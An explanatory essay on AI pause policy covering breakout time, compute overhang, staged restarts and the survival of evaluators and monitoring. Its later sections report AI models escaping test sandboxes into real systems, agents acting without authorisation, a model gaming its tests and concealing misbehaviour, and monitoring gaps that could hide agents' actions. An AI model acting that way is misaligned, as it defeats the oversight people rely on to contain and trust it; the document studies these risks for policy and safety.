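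The guarantee is the hardest condition to meet. Experts can check a proof, but the proof covers only the property it states. There is no agreed mathematical definition of safe behaviour for a general AI system, so PauseAI's condition, read literally, may amount to a permanent ban.

### Breakout time

Governments could also base the limit on breakout time, which is how long a capable, well-funded team would need to reach dangerous AI after deciding to defect. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea and was meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, governments would choose a breakout time long enough to detect and stop a defector, then restrict models and chips until any team would need at least that long.

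The limit can rule out a model that is harmless in itself, because a defector who starts with a model close to dangerous capability has little work left to do and can use the model to help with it. The limit would also have to tighten if someone leaked a stronger model or a more efficient training method.

Suppose reaching dangerous capability takes one training run of 10²⁷ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 8.55 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs 11.7 million chip-days.

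breakout time = preparation + 11.7 million ÷ number of chips

Assume that preparation takes 30 days if the team and software are ready, and a year if the team has dispersed.

| Chips available | Team | Preparation | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Ready | 30 days | 12 days | 42 days |
| 100,000 | Ready | 30 days | 117 days | 147 days |
| 100,000 | Dispersed | 365 days | 117 days | 482 days |
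| 32,000 | Dispersed | 365 days | 365 days | 2 years |
| 16,700 | Ready | 30 days | 700 days | 2 years |

An authorised restart with the same chips and people takes as long as a breakout because it goes through the same steps. Governments that wanted a two-year breakout time could disperse the developer's team and leave 32,000 chips, or keep the team together and leave about half as many. Either way, a developer allowed to resume would need two years instead of 42 days to finish the run. Advocates of a halt lasting decades can accept that delay, but it would make no sense for a pause meant to fix one sandbox.

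Saved checkpoints shorten both times. If the team with 100,000 chips had a checkpoint from halfway through the run, it would need about three months instead of five. Governments could order the developer to delete the checkpoint, but they would struggle to verify that no copies remained, because a copy could fit on a single hard drive.

The calculation leaves out failed runs, which would lengthen the breakout time, and help from existing models, which would shorten it. Because the estimate is so uncertain, governments should aim for a longer breakout time than they think they need. If they plan for one year but have overestimated by a factor of three, they would have only four months. Planning for three years would still give them a year after the same error.

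Joint control of chips could partly separate the two times. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several countries kept approving their use. If the locks held, a million chips could be ready for a joint restart while a defector could use only 16,700 of them. But Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also says that some of the hardware controls it proposes still need work. Locks would also not prevent a premature restart if all the countries holding keys agreed to it.

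MIRI's own draft agreement would allow a fairly short breakout time. A monitored cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours if its owner expelled the inspectors. Destroying chips and closing the factories might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues doubt this would be worth losing today's AI services. They rely instead on detection and enforcement, and possibly a cap on annual chip production. A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

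### What this view keeps and gives up

Even under this view, companies could continue to run existing models for customers. Research on alignment and on ways to verify what chips are doing would also continue. The technical body could evaluate models trained within the limits and use the results to adjust those limits. It could also allow larger runs for safety evaluations, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Factories could replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

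Developers would give up frontier pretraining, nearly all large-scale RL, and the research that makes both more efficient. They would also lose most of the teams that know how to do this work. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping these people employed in other jobs and monitoring where they work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. This would reduce the chance that a rogue project hires them, but after ten years developers would have to train new teams.

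The halt would also hurt safety research, some of which requires studying stronger models. Scher and colleagues can fairly reply that there is plenty to do first, since developers still can't reliably stop current models from gaming their rewards or deceiving users. But meeting the condition about aligning superintelligence will eventually require evidence from more capable systems. The treaty therefore needs a way to approve a few larger experiments before the halt ends, and the exception for safety evaluations could provide one if governments applied it generously.

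### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Supporters reply that the largest data centres are easy to see from space and that a few companies make nearly all the essential parts of AI chips. Small sites are the harder problem. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit to the definition of a registrable cluster, and estimated that this would nearly double the cost of a secret network. Scher and colleagues also estimate that between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s may already be in China.

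A more basic weakness of the draft is that its two main members, the United States and China, could each veto an inspection of itself, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the Executive Council. Each could still learn of a violation by the other from its own intelligence agencies or from whistleblowers. The agreement would then allow sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. That might deter a small country, but threatening a nuclear power with strikes is extremely dangerous. An automatic right to a limited number of inspections would be a better rule than requiring consensus.

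Scher and colleagues concede that society would lose real benefits. Existing models and specialised research would preserve some of the gains, but not whatever more capable general models could have contributed to medicine and science. Whether a delay is worth this loss depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. At the 10% chance of extinction they use, a delay of decades is easy to defend. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 would reasonably reject it.

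Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warned early about the dangers of AI, worries that excessive fear could turn a pause into a permanent taboo. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI, including help against other threats to its survival. PauseAI replies that stating clearly when development should resume would reduce this risk, and proposes resuming once provably safe AI is possible. Setting a condition is the right approach, but one that nobody can meet provides little reassurance. MIRI's conditions are more achievable, though either superpower could prolong the halt even after everyone else thought the conditions had been met. The Council could at least be required to publish, at each three-year review, which conditions remain unmet and what evidence would satisfy them.

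Military programmes are the hardest case. The draft covers them but lets sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. A government that wanted to cheat would choose such a site. Scher and colleagues reply that even classified projects usually buy chips through traceable suppliers and need many staff, any of whom might report a violation. The rule that owners must switch off chips if inspectors can't verify their use should also apply to the military. Neither superpower has an obvious reason to accept that rule for its own armed forces unless it believes a secret project on the other side would be worse.

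## Whether compute held ready makes the restart more dangerous

The halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would make any restart slow. A separate worry, called overhang, is that if the chips stay in place, the first large training run after a pause could produce a model far more capable than any that people have studied.

### The argument and its supporters

Chip makers keep selling chips during a pause, so developers end it with more computing power than they had at the start. Researchers also keep finding better training methods, so developers can get more from each chip. A developer that then puts all its new chips and methods into one run takes a larger step than any it took before the pause.

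The argument is that compute held ready allows a larger jump in capability between the last model trained before the pause and the first one trained after it. Without the pause, the developer would have trained several models of intermediate strength, and each would have given it a chance to find out where its monitors and sandboxes fail. On any given date, though, a developer that has paused is probably still behind where it would otherwise have been.

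Sam Altman used the argument in February 2023 as a reason to build powerful AI sooner. He reasoned that an early start would leave less unused computing power, making a slow takeoff (the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it) more likely. In September 2023, in an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI development, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because capabilities could jump when it ended.

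Some people who want to slow AI down also worry that compute held ready makes a restart more dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls the chips left unused under a long international agreement "dry tinder", because they could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Its scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040 therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably a way for each side to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. The group considers this less important for a pause within one country, which would be short anyway.

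Computing time can't be saved up. A chip that sits idle for six weeks does no extra work afterwards, so a developer that keeps its existing chips and buys no more adds nothing to the hardware overhang. New chips, better methods and stockpiled training data do accumulate. The old chips matter mainly because they let the developer apply a year's worth of new methods at full scale on the first day of the restart.

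### How much a pause adds to the next run

Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the training method uses it. Twice the chips, or a method that needs half as many, doubles it. The growth in available effective compute during a pause is

growth = (h × a)^T

where *h* is the yearly growth in hardware, *a* is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and *T* is the length of the pause in years. A reasonable value for *h* is 2.5, close to the 2.6 that Epoch AI reports for computing capacity.

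The value of *a* is much less certain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of pretraining performance had been falling about threefold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also counted post-training, estimated a fall of roughly 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. His figures measure how much less computing later developers need to match an earlier model. They can train on a stronger model's answers, which the leader can't do, so his figures probably overstate progress at the frontier.

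| Yearly efficiency growth (*a*) | 11 days | Six weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 7.5 times |
| 16 | 1.12 times | 1.53 times | 40 times |
| 60 | 1.16 times | 1.78 times | 150 times |

Even at the highest value of *a*, neither OpenAI's 11-day pause nor a six-week delay like Anthropic's would double the effective compute available for the next run.

Effective compute also rises in steps when a developer never pauses. If the developer starts a large run every six months, effective compute grows 2.7 times from one run to the next at the lowest value of *a*. A six-week pause raises that to 3.5 times, which is hardly a new kind of risk. A year's pause would raise it to 20 times, and a five-year pause would multiply the usual step by about 24,000. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to the pauses of 2026, though it is a serious objection to long halts.

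These figures are an upper estimate for the chosen values, because the formula applies the usual rate of improvement in chips and methods throughout the pause. If the developer bought no chips for a year while its methods improved threefold, the growth would be 3 times instead of 7.5. If chips and methods both improved at half their usual logarithmic rate, so that 2.5 and 3 became their square roots, the growth would be 2.7 times.

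### Whether chips and methods keep improving

Defenders of a pause reply that developers buy chips because they plan to use them, and will order fewer if they can't train. This is plausible for a halt of several years, since chip makers would build fewer factories, but in a six-week pause the chips already on order would still arrive. The reply is also weaker if developers can use the chips to serve customers. Under the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposes, a developer could keep buying chips and earning money from them, and could use all of them for training if the government lifted the rule.

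Defenders also argue that methods improve more slowly without large experiments. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and researchers often find out only by trying it. But a limit on large runs also gives researchers a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports the most direct evidence, a note in which Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while pretraining waits. He expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. This is a company's estimate of its own work, and he gives no number. If the research made up for a third of a six-week delay, for example, the company would be set back four weeks, and two weeks' worth of progress would be ready for the January run.

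That work also has fewer researchers than before. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. The company also assesses important new algorithms for safety and monitorability before using them in training. This is a sensible response to overhang, because a method already examined in isolation is less likely to cause a surprise when it is combined with a dozen others in a large run.

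AI systems can take over some of the research that people have left. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company, mainly found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This finding rests partly on the company's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

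A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for overhang. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the old rate corresponded to growth of 7.5 times a year, then twice the speed means growth of 7.5², or about 56, times a year. With hardware still growing 2.5 times a year, *a* would be about 22. Effective compute would then grow 1.6 times during a six-week pause, instead of 1.26 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives growth of between 1.35 and 2 times over the same period.

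But METR did not observe a pause. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its researchers could still learn from large runs and use increasingly capable AI assistants. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier growth used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is good evidence that methods can improve quickly without faster growth in compute, but only weak evidence that they would do so without large runs.

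How much AI can speed up research during a pause depends on what the pause covers. OpenAI stopped internal use of its most capable models in September, so its researchers could not use them to speed up their work. Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, and its researchers can use its newest models after the 14-day wait.

Evidence from 2025 supports those who expect progress to continue. That October, Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and lead writers Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. The gains on this and similar tests came largely without larger training runs. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments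 were writing laws that assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering.

These gains still depended on RL, which uses a lot of compute and which OpenAI's pauses stopped. They are better evidence about a halt like Anthropic's, where pretraining waits and RL may continue. Such a halt causes less overhang because improvements reach finished models as they arrive instead of accumulating for the next run. A pause that stopped nearly everything would hold back more progress and might release more of it at the end.

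### How long one developer can wait

When a developer pauses alone, its rivals can carry on. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

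Leads of that size don't last long. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls a six-week delay substantial, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If "a few" means three, the delay could use up half of Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival. He puts the lead over China at six to 12 months, a little higher than the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight. Mowshowitz thinks it is larger than Amodei says, particularly if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself.

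Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The releases show how quickly a rival can fill a gap in the market. They don't show how much Anthropic's delay harms its competitive position, because Google must have trained the models before the delay could make any difference. That harm will come later in 2027, when Anthropic has no new base model to compete with whatever Google trained over the winter.

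Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The company had also just raised about $81 billion from its listing, so it can afford to wait. For Anthropic, at least, the pressure to restart will probably come from falling behind rather than running out of money.

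A simple model gives an idea of how long a developer can pause before it loses its lead:

longest pause = (lead − time to rebuild) ÷ (1 − share of progress that continues)

The time to rebuild is how long the developer needs to get back to full speed after deciding to restart. The table assumes that the developer makes a third of its normal progress during the pause and none during the rebuilding, and that rivals keep up their usual pace.

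| Lead | Time to rebuild | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (over an American rival) | 2 weeks | Just under 4 months |
| 3 months (over an American rival) | 3 months | None |
| 9 months (over China) | 2 weeks | Almost 13 months |
| 9 months (over China) | 3 months | 9 months |

Keeping chips ready lets a developer pause for longer. A developer that needs three months to rebuild has to start when its lead falls to three months, whatever the results of its safety tests, while one that can resume in two weeks can wait for better evidence. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about the United States as a whole, which could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Advocates of reducing capacity are right that keeping chips ready makes a hasty restart possible, but in a unilateral pause, a developer without ready chips may have to restart hastily to keep its lead.

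No company would wait until its lead was gone. If the pressure becomes hard to resist when half the lead is left, the figure in the first row of the table falls to a month and a half. OpenAI's largest run was on hold for no more than 39 days. A single American developer can therefore probably keep to its safety conditions for one or two months, or longer if the nearest rival is far behind. All the American developers together might keep to theirs for most of a year.

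A company that loses its lead can regain it, which should reduce the pressure somewhat. According to the AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers and using American algorithms. An American company that had fallen behind could also learn from what its rivals publish. But the pressure eases only if the company's managers believe at the time that they can catch up.

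A longer pause requires the rivals to stop too. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both regulation within one country and international restraint, but more so about international restraint. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

### Restarting in stages

A developer doesn't have to use all the compute it has accumulated in its first run after a pause. It can begin with a run no more powerful than the last one before the pause, test the result, and increase effective compute by a limited factor with each later run. OpenAI kept smaller runs going while its largest was on hold, which is a partial precedent for this approach.

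Suppose a year has passed, the developer has 2.5 times as many chips, and its methods are three times as efficient. If the rule allows effective compute to double at most between tests, the restart looks like this:

| Stage | Training compute (last run before the pause = 1) | Effective compute | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 2 times |
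| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 times |

A limit on chip numbers alone would not account for improvements in methods. If methods had become three times as efficient, a run using the old amount of computing power would already be a threefold step. At 16 times, it would be a larger jump than the whole restart in the table. Since nobody knows *a* well, the developer should start with a very small run and compare its loss with that of older models on the same text.

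Training four separate models takes almost twice as much compute as training one, because the first three stages together use 2.33 units, nearly as much as the final run. Training one model and stopping for tests at the same points, 13%, 27% and 53% of the way through the run, uses less. If the run took 90 days and each round of tests took a week, the restart would take 111 days. The stops fall at equal ratios of compute because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute. Stopping every 22 days would put too many of the tests late in the run.

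A half-trained model can seem weaker than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably, and many of its skills emerge only during RL. Before each round of tests, the developer should therefore copy the checkpoint, finish training the copy on a short schedule and give it some RL. The tests then show roughly what a thief or a careless employee could make of the model. For a restart of RL, the limit could apply to the number of attempts the model makes between tests, and the tests should probably be more frequent because RL can add skills quickly.

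Staging can't guarantee that capabilities will rise smoothly. Some methods help more in large runs than in small ones, so results from the early stages may lead the developer to underestimate the later ones, and a dangerous skill can appear within a single doubling. A smaller limit, such as 1.5 times, would reduce this risk but take five steps instead of three for the same growth. The developer also has to be willing to stop at a bad result, which is easier after using 13% of the run's budget than after using 90%.

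After a long halt, a staged restart would take years. Catching up on five years of growth at 7.5 times a year would take 15 doublings, which at three months each would last nearly four years. Developers would press for larger steps, and any developer that skipped a few would overtake the rest, so all of them would need the same limit and someone to enforce it.

The AI Futures Project's worry that compute held ready is dry tinder is harder to answer, because it concerns an agreement that breaks down. If an agreement between the United States and China collapsed after five years, neither would wait for tests between doublings of compute while the other might be racing ahead. Because a treaty meant to last that long may not end in an orderly way, it has to restrict chips and research from the beginning, as MIRI's draft does.

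## Whether evaluators and trained teams survive a pause

A staged restart works only if somebody can test the model at every stage. Every other way of ending a pause on evidence also depends on testing, so all sides want to keep evaluation capacity, meaning the tests, staff, computing power and model access needed to establish what a model can do and how it behaves. In August, OpenAI let safety work resume before other work. The AI Futures Project would try to exempt testing from its nine-month rule. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which would end nearly all frontier training, allows larger runs for safety evaluations.

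### What has to be ready on the day

| What assessors need | Why the restart depends on it | How a pause can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tests | A model that passes everything shows only that it has outgrown the tests | Tasks leak, and better ways of running existing models raise their scores |
| Baseline results | They show whether the repairs changed anything | The developer deletes old models or can no longer run them |
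| Staff | Somebody has to notice when a result is wrong | People leave or move to other work |
| Computing power | Rare behaviour shows up only over many runs | The developer rents out the chips |
| Model access | Assessors need to see the model's reasoning and test it without its safeguards | The developer shuts the model off or withdraws permission |
| Independence | An assessor has to be able to refuse | The assessor comes to depend on the developer's money or goodwill |

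Baselines are easy to lose by accident, because nobody knows which old models will be needed for future tests. When OpenAI adopted a new set of monitorability tests, it ran the full set on four older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, to track changes over time. It could do this only because those models could still be run. It also published data and code for the tests, except some that use private material, so outsiders can repeat part of the comparison.

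### Tests at the end of their range

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert would need. METR fits a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 94% of one-hour tasks and a model with a 30-hour horizon completes 97%. Short tasks therefore hardly separate the two, and a reliable measurement needs plenty of tasks about as long as the horizon or longer.

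METR has few long tasks for testing models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more. If a model completed four of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks would run from 28% to 99%. In early September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

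A model's test results can also change because the analysis changes, even if the model stays the same. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The choice of analysis matters more as models approach the top of the range the tests can measure. A developer that wants usable baselines after a long pause should keep complete test records so that assessors can recalculate the old scores with the new method.

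Cheating made the measurement even less reliable in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
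| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a restart rule had allowed training to continue below a horizon of 24 hours, the same data could have supported either decision. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable in June, but the trend would be a poor guide after a long pause, when a single run might incorporate a year or more of new methods.

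Evaluators can do much of the work of building new long tasks while training is stopped. Suppose they write 20 tasks of about 40 hours each and have three experts attempt every one to establish how long it takes. The attempts would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of work for one person. Neither the writing nor the attempts require a frontier model, so even the strictest pause could allow them. Evaluators would need the models to check that the tasks are hard for models and that models can't cheat on them.

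### Stopping the tests as well

Tests can be dangerous. In late July Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after discovering that models had got into real systems during such tests. It also briefly stopped its internal tests. It found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic then built a classifier that monitors models for attempts to break out or unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, then restarted internal testing. Outside testing resumed under new rules, which Anthropic also follows. By default the test environment has no internet access, and testers check its configuration before every evaluation. They tell the model what it may and may not touch,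 and monitor it live. Internal and outside testing were both running again by 31 August.

During the halt, outsiders could not measure how good Anthropic's newest models were at breaking into systems, which the company needed to know to decide how strong its new sandboxes had to be. Pausing tests generally creates this problem because a developer wants evidence that an environment will contain a model before putting the model inside, but much of that evidence comes from putting it inside and seeing whether it gets out.

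Under Anthropic's rules, testers have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses before an evaluation starts. The model then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers do this offline, under close supervision, and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the inner sandbox fails and the outer one holds, they learn about the weakness without an incident. Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.

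Developers can gather some evidence from existing records, without running new tests. Anthropic ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal evaluations. Where staff had used its sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to the compromise of an outside system. OpenAI's review of past activity led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Reviewing old records is safe and takes few resources, but it can't show what a stronger model would do.

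Simulation gets closer to that. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 RL environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in imitations of that summer's incidents. Another model simulated the response to each action, so no real systems were at risk. The cheating model tried to break out and attack simulated systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment provides useful evidence about a cause of the incidents, and a ban on all training would have prevented the experiment. Its weakness is that a model may behave better or worse than it would with real responses if it recognises that they are simulated.

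A sensible pause would therefore stop tests that can reach live systems and allow sealed tests to continue. NDTV reported that OpenAI's September halt covered evaluation as well as training, yet the company's most useful evidence came from break-out tests it ran before restarting. A company can make that exception during its own pause, but a law or treaty has to include it in advance, or inspectors will have to forbid the tests they need.

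### How much outside reviewers can see

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that were based on private information. METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

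METR explained in the same post why this kind of access will become less adequate. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches fairly open misbehaviour would probably catch worse. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's perfect results in OpenAI's August behaviour tests could mean that it behaves well or that it has learned to avoid detection. Telling which requires information about how the company trained and monitored the model, which an outsider does not get by querying the finished product.

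METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried out deeper access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers wanted to find out how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or avoid the monitoring.

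The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest run and been through the September pause. The company received a 61-page report, so its engineers knew far more than the public did.

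CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives the reviewers' estimate that the monitoring system was set up to check only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. In the invented safety case described earlier, monitors missed one escape in 20, which left ten unnoticed in a run of a million episodes. If such monitors covered 94% of the activity, and escapes were equally likely in the rest, they would miss 11% of escapes, or an expected 21 or so. At 75% coverage they would miss 29%, or about 58. An assessor judging a restart would need a more recent coverage figure, which would probably be better, because the estimate describes OpenAI's system up to 21 July, before the company expanded it.

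In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

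| Arrangement | What the reviewers could use | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its reasoning and written answers | Conclusions that OpenAI had a legal right to block if they relied on private information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, with no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions |
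| METR at Anthropic, from October | Most of what an internal risk assessor sees | Their own assessments, with redactions only in categories fixed beforehand |

Under the October terms, METR can report on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has no veto. If Anthropic removes something, METR may say so publicly and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Only METR has this status. A middle tier of evaluators can also publish without permission but sees less than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

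Tech Trenches complained that outsiders could not verify Anthropic's delayed pretraining run. METR's team can probably see whether the run has begun and what work is holding it up, so a short public statement from METR in January would answer much of that complaint. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is harder, and the exclusion of architecture could matter there because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

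Mowshowitz thinks the companies have only partly kept the promise of employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. Others doubt that six people are enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He sells security services, but his point about numbers is fair. Reviews by one or two people have still found real faults. In March a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities, much as it later did at OpenAI. Small teams can evidently find vulnerabilities, but they are much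 less able to show that a system has none, which is what a restart decision depends on.

Independent evaluators also have to survive the pause. METR looks fairly secure financially, with about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. It has had two security incidents this year, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. An evaluator that keeps unpublished tests and confidential findings through a long pause is an attractive target for theft, and leaked tests would be useless for the restart.

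### Moving people or losing them

Anthropic moved staff to security and safety work twice in 2026. In the spring, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers. In the autumn, it moved dozens of technical employees, with more than 100 to follow. Mathur reports that those still to move include some of the company's senior technical team leaders.

The spring transfers seem to have preserved skill well. Product teams stopped most work on new features, so the people who moved missed little, and each team had definite criteria for going back. The autumn moves are riskier for the training programme because they take people from the teams that will have to run the January pretraining. A senior engineer who moves to the security team still knows why a run failed two years ago, but may not be there to help if the January run starts to fail the same way. However, *Anthropic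 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was planned and not a response to an incident, so Anthropic could choose whom to move and arrange a handover.

Moving engineers from training to review may even improve the evidence for a restart. Engineers who built RL environments know how models exploit them, and Anthropic had too few people to judge this. In the spring it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every environment that the automated review flagged. In August some high-risk environments stayed paused until somebody could review them by hand. If 500 environments needed four hours of review each, ten reviewers would take five weeks and twenty would take two and a half.

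But adding people to security does not automatically add evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where the July incidents happened. A product engineer who changes teams can close a network security gap within weeks, but probably needs longer to learn how to design a test that a model can't cheat on, or to recognise when a model is pretending to behave well.

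There is little public evidence on whether pauses make people leave. The senior safety staff who Axios reported had left OpenAI did so before the August pause was announced, so their departures don't show that stopping work drove anyone away. Anthropic's transfers kept people employed. All the pauses so far have been short, so nobody has yet had to keep a frontier training team together through a year without training.

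As a simple model of the risk, suppose a restart depends on ten specialised skills, such as diagnosing a failing run or interpreting one kind of safety test, and each employee has a 15% chance of leaving in a year. The table shows the chance that at least one skill is lost entirely.

| People who have each skill | Six-week pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 55% |
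| 3 | Under 0.1% | 19% |

These figures hold only if people leave independently and nobody trains a replacement. Colleagues often follow one another to a new employer, so the lower rows are too optimistic. A developer expecting a long pause should have at least three people who can do each job and, where the pause allows, have them practise it on small runs. Paying people to stay would also help, although a researcher who wants to train frontier models may leave for a rival that still does.

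### When models do part of the work

Keeping the staff is not enough if they depend on models that the pause switches off. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the engineers could fully delegate up to a fifth of their tasks to Claude, and that many worried about losing deeper skills in writing and reviewing code. They also asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer chances to learn from experienced people. The survey is more than a year old, and METR's October investigation suggests that AI now contributes much more to Anthropic's research.

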